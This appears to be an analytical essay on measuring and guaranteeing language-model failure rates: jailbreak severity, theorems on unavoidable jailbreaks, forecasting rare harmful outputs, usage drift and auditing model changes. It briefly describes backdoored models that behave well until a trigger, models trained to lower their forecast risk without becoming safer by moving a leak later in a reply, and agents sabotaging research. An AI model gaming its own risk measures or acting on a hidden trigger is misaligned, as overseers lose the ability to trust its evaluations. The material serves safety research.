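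The effort claim should also include what an attacker gains. Anthropic has drafted a five-level severity scale for jailbreaks in cybersecurity. It adds up scores for how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily they can turn it into an attack, and how easily they can find it. If the first score is zero, the jailbreak gets the lowest rating regardless of the others. An effort claim also needs a date, because the rating can change over time. A jailbreak that made a model reveal the Log4Shell software flaw would have been serious in December 2021, before other tools could find the flaw, but would have no severity today because every scanner detects it.

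Splitting the guarantee between ordinary and malicious users lets a developer cheat by reclassifying failures as attacks. If it finds three failures in 100,000 ordinary conversations and reclassifies two of them, the measured rate falls by two-thirds. Honest disagreement is also likely, because security professionals test systems with many of the same requests that criminals make. Anthropic's draft distinguishes the two by context, including who is doing the work and with whose permission. The developer should set the rule for classifying users before it sees which conversations failed, and count doubtful cases as ordinary. It also needs a rule for honest users whose agents read hostile text on a website. These users belong in the guarantee for ordinary users because they bear the harm, but testing that risk requires simulated attackers.

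### Whether jailbreaks are unavoidable

If a developer could prevent every jailbreak, b would be zero and this problem would not arise. Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) argue in *Mission Impossible* that this is impossible under certain assumptions. They divide a prompt into a concept, such as a dangerous device, and the wording around it. For each prompt, a model assigns probabilities to many possible replies, including harmful ones. A wording jailbreaks the model if it raises the total probability of harmful replies to at least a small threshold t. If that probability is exactly t, an attacker needs 1/t attempts on average to get one harmful reply.

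The theorem assumes that safety training makes harmful replies less likely without removing them from the set of possible replies. It also assumes that an attacker can shift the probabilities by a limited amount by changing the wording. The chance that a jailbreak exists within the attacker's reach, taken over the models that training might produce, is then at least

1 − γ · (1 − Φ)

Φ lies between 0 and 1, and rises with the attacker's power to shift the probabilities and with the number of harmful replies relative to safe ones. γ is larger when training concentrates the model's behaviour in a region so safe that the attacker can't shift it far enough to make it harmful. If Φ is 0.99, the attacker's minimum chance of success is 99% when γ is 1, 50% when γ is 50, and zero when γ is 100. Although the theorem is titled "Jailbreak is unavoidable", it doesn't guarantee the attacker any chance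 of success when γ is large enough.

The theorem also assumes that the model works alone, while developers now add classifiers that can block a reply after the model has written it. Anthropic says that in over 99% of cases its updated classifier blocks the method Amazon reported. A filter that sometimes fails still leaves harmful replies possible, so similar reasoning could apply to the model and filter together, but with a much lower probability of harm per attempt. Lowering that probability from 1% to one in a million raises the average number of attempts needed to get a harmful reply from 100 to a million, which gives the developer many chances to ban the account. The theorem does not account for bans, prices or time limits. Su and colleagues also acknowledge that it may not fully account for conversations of several turns, which could help attackers.

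Their own experiment shows that training can reduce attack success without eliminating it. A change to a standard training method lowered the average success rate of a set of attacks from 42.0% to 37.0% on HarmBench, and from 28.4% to 20.9% on 100 AdvBench prompts. The model was small by current standards, so the size of the improvement is weak evidence of what to expect from models released in 2026.

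Experience supports the theorem's conclusion, though not necessarily its reasoning. AISI has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, and Anthropic thinks that making any model fully robust is "probably impossible". A developer therefore has no basis for claiming that b is zero. But the theorem doesn't imply that b is close to one for an attacker with $300 or ten hours, and developers can test directly whether it is.

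### Choosing between one guarantee and two

A single mixed guarantee would be enough if the rate of successful attacks were predictable. Developers could test this by registering monthly forecasts of successful attacks per 100,000 conversations, then publishing the results. The forecasts would have to stay accurate after someone publishes a new jailbreak and after a competitor strengthens its safeguards, since these events are the most likely to change attackers' behaviour. Independent testers could also open accounts that imitate known kinds of misuse, without telling the staff who monitor for it. If the developer detected only 60 of 100 such accounts, it would know that its count of hostile users was probably far too low.

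The forecasts might succeed for abusive text or petty fraud, where many attackers each do limited harm and a developer sees enough cases to learn from. For these harms, one mixed rate would give the public most of the information it needs. For help with a biological weapon, years of accurate forecasts would provide little evidence about the one capable group that had not yet tried, so the developer should separately state the effort required to get that help, even if its mixed rate has always been low.

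## Rare requests and rare failures

Ordinary users can also encounter failures that no test has revealed, either because someone asks for something nobody has asked for before or because the model gives a disastrous answer to a question it has handled well thousands of times. In the sum Σ P(x) · f(x), the unusual request has a very small share P(x), while the familiar question has a very small chance of failure f(x). The two problems need different methods, because a developer can repeat a known request as often as it likes but can't test a kind of request it has never seen.

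### Estimating the share of unseen requests

A log contains no examples of unseen requests, but it does show how often new kinds have been turning up. Alan Turing and I. J. Good found a way to use this information while breaking codes at Bletchley Park, and Good published it in 1953, according to *Besting Good–Turing* (2025). The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next request is of an unseen kind is

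(number of kinds that appear exactly once) / (number of requests)

If 8,000 kinds of request appear exactly once in a log of 100,000 requests, the estimated chance that the next request will be of a new kind is 8%. This is because a request removed from the log at random has an 8% chance of being the only one of its kind. If all requests are independent draws from one distribution, the next request is drawn the same way as the removed one, so it has almost the same chance of being new.

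*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a bound on the error of this estimate. For 100,000 requests, the true share is within about 1.6 percentage points of the estimate, with 95% confidence. Narrowing the margin to 0.1 points would take about 26 million requests.

Chat logs often violate the assumption of independence. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports that 39% of conversations in a large version of WildChat are "templated", meaning that at least 100 conversations begin with the same 500 characters. Such repetition can make the other requests look less varied than they are. If 39,000 of the 100,000 requests in the example came from templates and none of those was the only one of its kind, the estimate for the remaining 61,000 would be 13% instead of 8%.

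A high estimate of the share of unseen kinds doesn't necessarily mean a high failure rate. If testers graded all 100,000 requests and found no failures, the clean-run formula would bound the overall failure probability at about 0.003%, including failures on unseen kinds. The estimate matters more to testers who write prompts for each known kind of request. Their tests would miss 8% of use, so their bound on the overall failure probability couldn't be lower than 8%.

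### How finely to sort requests

The estimate depends heavily on what counts as a kind. Here are three ways of sorting an invented log of 100,000 requests:

| Requests sorted by | Kinds seen once | Estimated chance that the next request is new |
|---|---|---|
| Broad topic | 20 | 0.02% |
| Topic, task and language | 8,000 | 8% |
| Exact wording | 85,000 | 85% |

*Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) shows the same effect with data from movement sensors. It estimates the share of use that falls in states with too few observations. Sorting by activity alone gave 14 states. Adding the sensor's tilt raised this to 44, then adding the intensity of movement raised it to 78, and the share with too little data rose each time. With still finer sorting, about 95% of use fell in states with fewer than five observations.

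The best kinds of request for a guarantee would be those in which the model fails about equally often on each request. Broad topics such as "medication" are too coarse for this, but *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) points out that sorting by exact wording inflates the estimate because it counts every paraphrase as a new kind.

The closest measurements for chat logs come from engineers who build caches, which reuse a stored answer when a new prompt resembles an old one. *InstCache* (2024) tested a caching program called GPTCache on English prompts from WildChat. GPTCache found a match for 22.0% of prompts at a similarity threshold of 0.9 and for 17.7% at 0.95, so roughly 80% had no match. These figures are not Good–Turing estimates, and some of the matches were wrong.

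Similarity scores are also a poor way to define kinds of request. In *TweakLLM*, Cheema, Aamir and colleagues (2025) ran the same caching method on pairs of Quora questions that people had labelled as duplicates or not. Raising the similarity threshold from 0.70 to 0.97 cut the share of wrong matches from about 10% to 3%, but the program then found only a fifth of the true duplicates and would have counted the rest as new.

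### Extrapolating from near misses

A test with no failures can still contain near misses. A model that complies with a harmful request once in 1,000 tries will almost always look safe in a single try. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use such near misses in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to forecast failures among a much larger number of requests. They call the chance that a prompt produces a given behaviour the prompt's elicitation probability. For one exact prompt, this is f(x).

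The method predicts how the highest elicitation probability grows with the number of prompts. The researchers first convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that among the highest scores

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation set. To forecast the highest score among n prompts, they extend the line to the point where S(ψ) = 1/n.

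On such a line, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −ln p by the same factor. Suppose the highest elicitation probability, p, is 0.01% among 100 prompts and 0.1% among 1,000. Then −ln p falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If it keeps falling at that rate, it reaches 5.2 at 10,000 prompts and 3.9 at 100,000, so the forecast probabilities are about 0.6% and 2%.

The main experiment concerned instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 requests for each, and the researchers split these into small evaluation sets and large simulated deployments. The forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true highest probability 86% of the time, compared with 72% across all the sizes tested.

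Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is. The method underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a log-normal baseline. The baseline fits a bell curve to all the scores, while the method fits a line to only the highest ones.

However, some of the misses must have been very large. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of the same forecasts were within one order of magnitude, the other 28% must have missed by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 3,000. These misses probably concerned tiny probabilities, since the average absolute error was below two percentage points. The probabilities were so small partly because the researchers measured the chance of one exact sentence. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled whole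 answers and checked for a keyword, and the average error was only a factor of about 1.5.

Small chances can also add up over many prompts, as they do over the steps of an agent episode. If each of 10,000 prompts has a 0.01% chance of producing the behaviour, the chance that at least one answer shows it is 63%. Forecasts of this combined risk from 1,000 prompts were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

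The method assumes that evaluation and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* doesn't test what happens when the distributions differ, though it acknowledges that attackers may adapt to the model. Its simulated deployments were at most about 1,000 times the size of the evaluation sets, but a developer might want to extrapolate from thousands of prompts to billions.

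### When the evaluation set lacks a kind of request

The forecast can fail even when the distribution stays the same. Suppose the model fails half the time on a kind of prompt that makes up one in 10,000. An evaluation set of 900 prompts has a 91% chance of containing none of these, but a deployment of 90,000 would contain about nine. A line fitted to the scores of the other prompts can't predict how the model will handle the rare ones.

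Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, analyse this problem and find signs of it in real prompts. They measured the chance that a model's reply to WildChat prompts marked as toxic would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In an example they chose to show a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 was about 60 times too low. The generated requests in the earlier experiment probably varied less than real ones, which would make them easier to extrapolate from.

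A developer could apply the Good–Turing estimate to the evaluation prompts before trusting the forecast. If the estimate is high, important kinds may be missing. A low estimate would be less informative, because the error bound quoted above is about 17 percentage points with 900 prompts.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model to make its own failures easier to forecast. On the toxic prompts, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 3.2 while barely changing the model. They warn that a model can learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer, for example by moving a leak to later in its reply. They therefore recommend checking the trained model with measurements not used in training.

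### Rare answers to a familiar prompt

A model samples its answers at random, so it can fail on a prompt it usually handles well. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five small open models without jailbreaks. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most probable next token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it answered 74% of the requests harmfully at least once. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

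To avoid sampling so many answers, Angell and colleagues change the model's internal activations so that it produces harmful answers more often. They correct for the change by importance weighting, as testers can do for a skewed test suite. With 500 samples, they can estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000. At that probability, 500 ordinary samples would have a 5% chance of including even one harmful answer. The method requires access to the model's weights, so outside testers can't apply it to most commercial models.

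Wording can also greatly change the estimated failure rate. For one request, the most harmful of 25 ordinary rewordings raised Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. A low failure rate on one wording is therefore weak evidence of a low rate on the next user's wording. A category of requests defined only by meaning may also mix very safe and fairly unsafe prompts.

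Angell and colleagues used results from 30% of the reworded requests to accurately predict the highest risk among the other 70%. But this was an easy test, because a random split almost certainly put rewordings of every original request in both groups. The researchers suggest building a model of ordinary users' prompts and estimating failure rates over those prompts instead.

Three other studies from 2026 look for rare events in populations that researchers construct. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) turn random numbers into prompts, keep the prompts that produce the most extreme replies, and vary those to find still more extreme ones. If one prompt in ten passes each of four successive thresholds, one in 10,000 passes all four, but no step has to measure anything rarer than one in ten. The method needs no access to a model's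 weights, and the researchers used it to estimate how often GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce excessively long replies. They say the results do not estimate how common the behaviour is in deployment.

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) varies the details of standard maths problems. It finds, for example, that one version of gpt-oss-20b fails on 0.0254% of the variants of one problem. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) examines unusual completions rather than unusual prompts.

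| Method | The rare event it estimates | Population it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Good–Turing | A request of an unseen kind, whether or not the model fails | The users in the log |
| Jones and colleagues | The most dangerous prompt among many | Prompts like those in the evaluation set |
| Angell and colleagues | A harmful answer to a given prompt | Answers to prompts that testers choose |
| Eshra and colleagues | A prompt that produces an extreme reply | Prompts made from random numbers |
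| *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* | A variant that the model gets wrong | Variants of standard maths problems |

None of these methods estimates how often a model fails on the kinds of request that its log or evaluation set lacks.

### How long testing would take

Software engineers debated a similar problem decades earlier. In 1993, Butler and Finelli, as well as Littlewood and Strigini, argued that testing alone can't demonstrate very low failure rates. Suppose an aircraft's control software must fail at most once in a billion hours. By the clean-run formula, showing this at 95% confidence would take about 3 billion hours without a failure. One copy would need about 342,000 years, and 1,000 copies running in parallel would need about 342 years. Kaur's limit on what clean benchmark results can prove follows from the same arithmetic.

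AI services accumulate use much faster than aircraft do, but this does little to shorten the test. To show that a service will cause at most one catastrophe in ten years on average, a developer needs 30 years of use at the same volume without one. Doubling the traffic would double the evidence collected each day, but it would also halve the failure rate per conversation the developer had to demonstrate. Simulating ten times the real traffic would shorten the test to three years, which is still far longer than most model versions last.

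A clean record is also less reassuring about the future than people may expect. Suppose an assessor initially considers every failure probability between 0 and 1 equally likely. After n uses without a failure, the assessor's probability that the next n will also be free of failures is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), or about one half. Even after a million conversations without a failure, this assessor would see only about a 50% chance that the next million will have none.

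### Combining tests with other evidence

Engineers rarely rely on tests alone. For protection software, Zhao lists conservative Bayesian inference and evidence from sources other than testing among the assessor's tools. Bayesian inference updates an earlier belief with test results, and the conservative version assumes the least favourable earlier belief consistent with what the assessor is willing to claim.

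Suppose that the design of a system convinces an assessor, with confidence c, that its failure probability is at most one in a million. The assessor needs to show that it is at most one in 100,000. In the least favourable case, the failure probability is either exactly one in a million or just above one in 100,000. After n clean tests, the remaining doubt is

(1 − c) · 0.99999^n / [c · 0.999999^n + (1 − c) · 0.99999^n]

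If c is 90%, about 83,000 clean tests reduce the doubt to 5%, compared with 300,000 under the clean-run formula. If c is 70%, the assessor needs about 233,000. This reduction comes entirely from the earlier confidence, so it is justified only if the design supports that confidence. Assessors of reactor software can inspect the program and its specification, but nobody can yet read a large language model's weights well enough to support a similar claim about its behaviour.

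Separate safeguards may provide better evidence. Suppose a model produces a dangerous answer once in 10,000 uses and a filter misses one dangerous answer in 100. If the filter is equally good on every dangerous answer, users would see one in a million uses. If a tenth of the dangerous answers are of a kind the filter never catches, and it misses one in 100 of the rest, users would see about 11 in a million uses.

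Testing the filter also requires many dangerous answers. To support a claim that it misses at most one in 100, testers would need it to catch about 300 in a row. If the model produces only one dangerous answer in every 10,000 uses, collecting 300 natural examples would take about 3 million uses, as many as testing the whole system directly. Testers can save time by provoking dangerous answers, but then they have to argue that the filter catches natural ones equally well.

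### Scoring forecasts of rare failures

Developers could test whether forecasts of rare behaviour are reliable enough to use in a guarantee by publishing them before a release and comparing them with what happens afterwards. OpenAI has done this only for fairly common misbehaviour. In a harder test, a developer would use 100,000 evaluation conversations to forecast the rate of a behaviour expected once in 10 million conversations, then count the cases in the first 100 million conversations after release.

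If such a forecast is correct, the developer should find about ten cases, and almost always between 4 and 17. If the true rate is ten times higher, the developer should find about 100, so a serious underestimate would be obvious. Grading is the main difficulty, because a grader that wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 10,000 would raise about 10,000 false alarms for people to check. Developers should therefore choose behaviours that people can recognise easily, such as a reply that turns into gibberish. They should also score underestimates separately from overestimates.

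The developer could also predict what share of later requests will be of an unseen kind, using a sorting rule published in advance. If the failure forecasts were too low, it could check whether the missed failures came mainly from new kinds of request or from familiar ones. New kinds would call for a broader evaluation set, while familiar ones would call for more samples per prompt or a better curve.

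Accurate forecasts for many behaviours, over several releases and from more than one developer, would be a good reason to accept extrapolation alongside direct tests. Catastrophes are too rare for forecasts of them to be scored this way, so developers would have to rely on results for milder failures. Those results would apply best to accidents that leave near misses in the data. They would not apply to a model that behaves perfectly until it receives a particular signal, because its elicitation probability could be almost zero on every prompt in the evaluation set.

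## Usage that changes over time

Every estimate based on a log, including a forecast of rare failures, assumes that future requests will come from the same distribution as past ones, but people's requests change. A developer that uses last quarter's log as the reference distribution for next quarter therefore needs to know how much such a change could weaken its guarantee.

### What a shift can do to a guarantee

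The total variation distance δ measures how far apart two distributions are:

δ = ½ Σ |P_new(x) − P_old(x)|

The size of a shift in usage, δ, is the share of uses that would have to switch from one kind to another to turn the old distribution into the new one. If the model's failure rate on each kind of use stays the same, its overall failure probability can't change by more than δ. In the worst case, the model never failed on the uses that disappeared and always fails on the ones that replaced them. A guarantee that the failure probability is at most 0.1% therefore allows it to reach 5.1% after a 5% shift.

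The bound is loose because it doesn't account for how often the growing uses fail. If the developer has shown that no kind of use fails more than 2% of the time, a 5% shift adds at most 0.1 percentage points (5% × 2%), which gives a limit of 0.2%. If the developer also knows that users switched from editing text, which fails 0.1% of the time, to looking up facts, which fails 0.3% of the time, the increase is only 0.01 points (5% × 0.2%). Halving the estimated shift without knowing any failure rates would still leave a limit of 2.6%.

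### How much use has changed

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, had language models classify about 1.1 million messages from ChatGPT's consumer plans. The shares in the last row follow by subtraction:

| Topic | July 2024 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 36% | 24% |
| Practical guidance | 29% | 29% |
| Seeking information | 14% | 24% |
| Technical help | 12% | about 5% |
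| Multimedia | 2% | just over 7% |
| Everything else | about 7% | about 11% |

By these figures, δ was about 19% over the year, or roughly 5% a quarter if the change was steady. The true distance could be larger, because changes within a topic don't appear in the table. The sample also excludes banned accounts, so it provides little evidence about changes in malicious use.

Total use of ChatGPT grew much faster than the mix of uses changed. ChatGPT had almost 350 million weekly users two years after its launch in November 2022, and more than 700 million by the end of July 2025. From June 2024 to June 2025, the share of messages related to work fell from 47% to 27%, but their number rose from 213 million to 716 million a day. A kind of use can therefore become a smaller part of the reference distribution while causing more failures in total.

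The mix of uses can also change considerably within a quarter. Anthropic regularly studies how people use Claude for its Economic Index. In the March edition, Anthropic (2026) reports that coursework fell from 19% to 12% of Claude.ai conversations between November 2025 and February 2026, while personal use rose from 35% to 42%. Even with only three categories (the third is work), that is a shift of 7 percentage points.

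Some changes reverse. In "directive" conversations, the user hands over a whole task with little back-and-forth. In the January edition, Anthropic (2026) reports that the share of these conversations rose from 27% in January 2025 to 39% in August, then fell to 32% in November. Extending the trend between the first two figures in a straight line would have given about 44% for November.

Use also moves between products. Coding and related tasks fell from 40% of Claude.ai conversations in March 2025 to 34% in November, while their share of API traffic rose. Anthropic attributes part of this shift to Claude Code, its coding agent. A developer that monitored only the chat product could conclude that coding was becoming less important, when some of it had moved to an agent that can do more damage.

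The move to agents also changes the sampling unit. In the June edition, Anthropic (2026) found that the median chat that produces a blog post or article takes 13 rounds, while the median Claude Code session that does so has a single human prompt. Agent use can grow rapidly. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026, interactive AI agents at the company worked six times as many hours as employees.

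A change in the measuring tool can also look like a change in usage. Anthropic reported that the share of automated conversations, which include directive ones, rose from 42% in March 2025 to 49% in August. But it used a newer model to classify the August conversations. With the older model, the August share was 45%, so more than half of the apparent seven-point rise came from the switch.

### Events, new users and new products

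How well a developer can prepare for a change depends on its cause. Many outside events follow the calendar. Personal use rises from about 35% of Claude conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, a bigger change than the one between November and February. On 14 April 2026, the day before the US filing deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May. School holidays probably also explain some of the fall in coursework. A developer can handle such cycles by sampling whole weeks and consulting logs from the same season a year earlier.

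New users are harder to anticipate, and they can change the failure rate as well as the mix of tasks. Anthropic found that people who had used Claude for at least six months had a success rate about five percentage points higher than newer users, as judged by Claude itself. The gap was still about three points when both groups brought the same narrowly defined tasks. Experienced users may write better prompts, or people who had poor results may have left. In either case, an influx of beginners could raise the failure rate even if the mix of tasks stayed the same. For ChatGPT, however, Chatterji and colleagues found that non-work use grew mainly through changes among existing users, so reweighting a log by sign-up date would not have predicted the growth.

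Developers know when they will launch a product feature, but not how many people will use it. After Anthropic added web search to Claude in March 2025, tasks that involve searching electronic sources rose from 0.03% to 0.49% of use. Multimedia requests to ChatGPT jumped when OpenAI released new image tools in spring 2025, then settled above their earlier level. An earlier section covers features that create entirely new kinds of use.

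### When the model changes what people ask

People also learn what to ask a model from its successes and failures. Anthropic estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded half the time on Claude.ai tasks that would take a person about 19 hours, compared with about two hours on METR's fixed set of tasks. Anthropic suggests that the figures differ because users break long tasks into steps, correct mistakes along the way, and bring tasks they expect to work. A failure rate measured on usage logs therefore partly reflects what users have learned to avoid.

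*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) presents a theory of this kind of feedback. A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. In this framework, the distribution of data depends on which model is in use. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data that result from its own use would produce the same model.

Suppose that long programming tasks cause most of an assistant's failures. If they make up a share s of the logs, the next model fails on 30% − s of them, because more examples make for better training. If the new model fails on a share g of these tasks, users respond by making them 25% − g/2 of all requests. Starting from logs in which s is 10%, three releases go as follows:

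| Release | Share in earlier logs | Failure rate on these tasks | Forecast failures, all requests | Share after release | Actual failures, all requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 20% | 2.0% | 15% | 3.0% |
| Second | 15% | 15% | 2.3% | 17.5% | 2.6% |
| Third | 17.5% | 12.5% | 2.2% | 18.8% | 2.3% |

The first forecast is a third too low, although the developer measured everything correctly. The error then shrinks with each release. The process settles when long programming tasks make up 20% of requests and fail 10% of the time. The forecast and actual failure rates are then both 2%, so last quarter's usage is a fair reference for the next quarter.

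Perdomo and colleagues prove conditions under which retraining converges in this way. In the example, it would not converge if users reacted more than twice as strongly to changes in the failure rate. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024), a paper on detecting this kind of drift, notes that a stable model can still have a higher risk than the best available model once each model's effect on the data is taken into account.

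Feedback can also make a model look better than it is. A later survey, *Performative Prediction* (2023), describes work in which inaccurate predictions reduce people's trust, which changes the later data. If an assistant's bad tax advice drives away everyone with tax questions, its failure rate falls even though its advice hasn't improved. A developer could measure feedback directly by keeping a random group of users on the old model for a month after a release. If their requests changed as much as everyone else's, the new model probably didn't cause the change.

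### Monitoring and renewal

The simplest response to drift is to sample only recent traffic. This is easy for a large service, but one with 250 conversations a week needs 12 weeks to collect the 3,000 failure-free conversations that support a 0.1% bound. By then, the oldest conversations are nearly three months old.

A developer can also compare each week's mix of uses with the reference distribution and suspend the guarantee when the difference passes a set trigger. The trigger has to allow for sampling noise. Two random samples of 10,000 conversations, sorted into 24 equally common categories, would differ by about 2.7% even if usage hadn't changed. With a million conversations in each sample, the difference would be about 0.3%. Finer categories would reveal more real changes but also increase this noise. Separate triggers for the riskiest uses, such as agents that can make payments, would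 be more informative than one trigger for all traffic.

The guarantee must also be renewed for each new model. At the pace of releases in OpenAI's simulation study, a guarantee for one version would last about two months. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises safety cases for AI alignment because, unlike those in established safety-critical industries, they are rarely treated as tools for managing hazards throughout a system's life.

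### Auditing changes in the model

Traffic data can't show whether the model itself has changed. Further training on one task can alter a model's behaviour on unrelated ones, and a regulator may not know that a developer has updated a certified model. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test that requires only sending prompts and reading the replies. The auditor gives the same prompts to the original model and the current one, and a program scores each reply from 0 to 1, for example for toxicity.

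The test works like a series of bets that the two sets of scores differ. The auditor starts with a stake of 1, and a small neural network trained on earlier results sets each new bet. If the models behave alike, no strategy can make money on average, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The auditor can therefore check the stake after every batch of prompts and report a change as soon as the stake reaches 20. This takes about 300 prompts if the stake grows by 1% per prompt. The auditor can also set a tolerance for small differences they consider harmless.

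Richter and colleagues tried the test on three small open models and on versions they had fine-tuned to remove the safety training. For Llama 3, the test detected even the versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time, using up to 2,000 prompts. It raised a false alarm less than 5% of the time for each of the three unchanged models.

That 5% limits only false alarms. Given enough prompts and some technical assumptions, the test will detect any change above the tolerance, but 300 prompts without an alarm do not bound the size of the change. The test also can't detect a change in use. If medical questions double but the model stays the same, its replies to the auditor's prompts stay the same too, even if its failure rate for users rises. In the sum Σ P(x) · f(x), the audit checks f(x) on chosen prompts, and traffic monitoring checks P(x).

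### Training that continues after release

A developer can also keep training a model on new requests so that it adapts as its tasks change. The UK AI Security Institute's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) includes such training in its argument that an AI agent will not sabotage research inside an AI company. Developers would train the agent through debate, in which AI systems point out flaws in each other's answers, and continue the training during deployment to keep the agent honest. According to the paper, this argument "is not strong with current techniques", and it applies only where some errors are tolerable, since the agent may make mistakes before training corrects them.

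Continued training conflicts with guarantees for a fixed version, because every update creates a new model. The guarantee would have to cover the training process instead, and the developer could audit each update for unwanted changes in behaviour. Training on logs that include the model's own answers can also make the model degenerate. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) cites research in which repeated training on generated text had this effect. The 2023 survey reports a proof that such retraining converges if the amount of generated data is small enough.

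### Harms that monitoring catches too late

Suppose an assistant has a million conversations a day, and a new kind of failure starts occurring in one conversation in 10,000. A developer that grades 10,000 random conversations a week will find about one case a week. If it investigates after three cases, or about three weeks, users will have encountered about 2,100 failures by then.

This delay may be acceptable for faulty spreadsheet formulas or rude replies, which the developer can correct. A bank may be able to reverse a mistaken payment. But nobody can make leaked medical records private again, recover a deleted file that had no other copy, or take back weapon instructions from someone who has read them. For these harms, the developer needs safeguards in place before the damage occurs, such as backups, human approval and limits on what an agent can access.

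Human approval becomes harder to rely on as agents do more. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even Anthropic's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce.

### Whether change is slow enough

Regular renewal could plausibly keep up with ordinary changes in use. The share of ChatGPT messages seeking practical guidance stayed the same for a year, and almost all the tasks in Anthropic's February 2026 sample had appeared in earlier samples. In OpenAI's simulations, usage under one model predicted usage under the next fairly well.

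Anthropic sorts conversations using a US government list of job tasks, so a new use may be filed under the nearest existing task. Task names also don't show what is at stake. "Modifying software to correct errors" could mean advice in a chat or an agent's changes to a live payment system.

The opposing view is that use changes fastest when a model gains new abilities, which is also when its failures can do more damage. The growth of web search and agents supports this. But search tasks made up only 0.49% of use even after growing about 16-fold, so they could have added at most about half a percentage point to the overall failure rate. They would break a 0.1% guarantee if most of them failed, but would hardly matter if 1% failed.

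Developers could help settle the question by publishing the weekly mix of uses before and after each release, with a failure rate for each category and a record of agents' permissions. They would need to reclassify older conversations whenever they changed the classifier. Outsiders could then calculate the bound a guarantee would have set from the previous quarter's log and check whether the next quarter's failure rate stayed within it. If 95% bounds held after about 19 of every 20 releases, including those that added major abilities, quarterly renewal would be a sound basis for guarantees against common, reversible failures. If the bounds failed mostly after releases that added new abilities, developers should let the guarantee lapse at each such release and limit access until they have tested the new uses.
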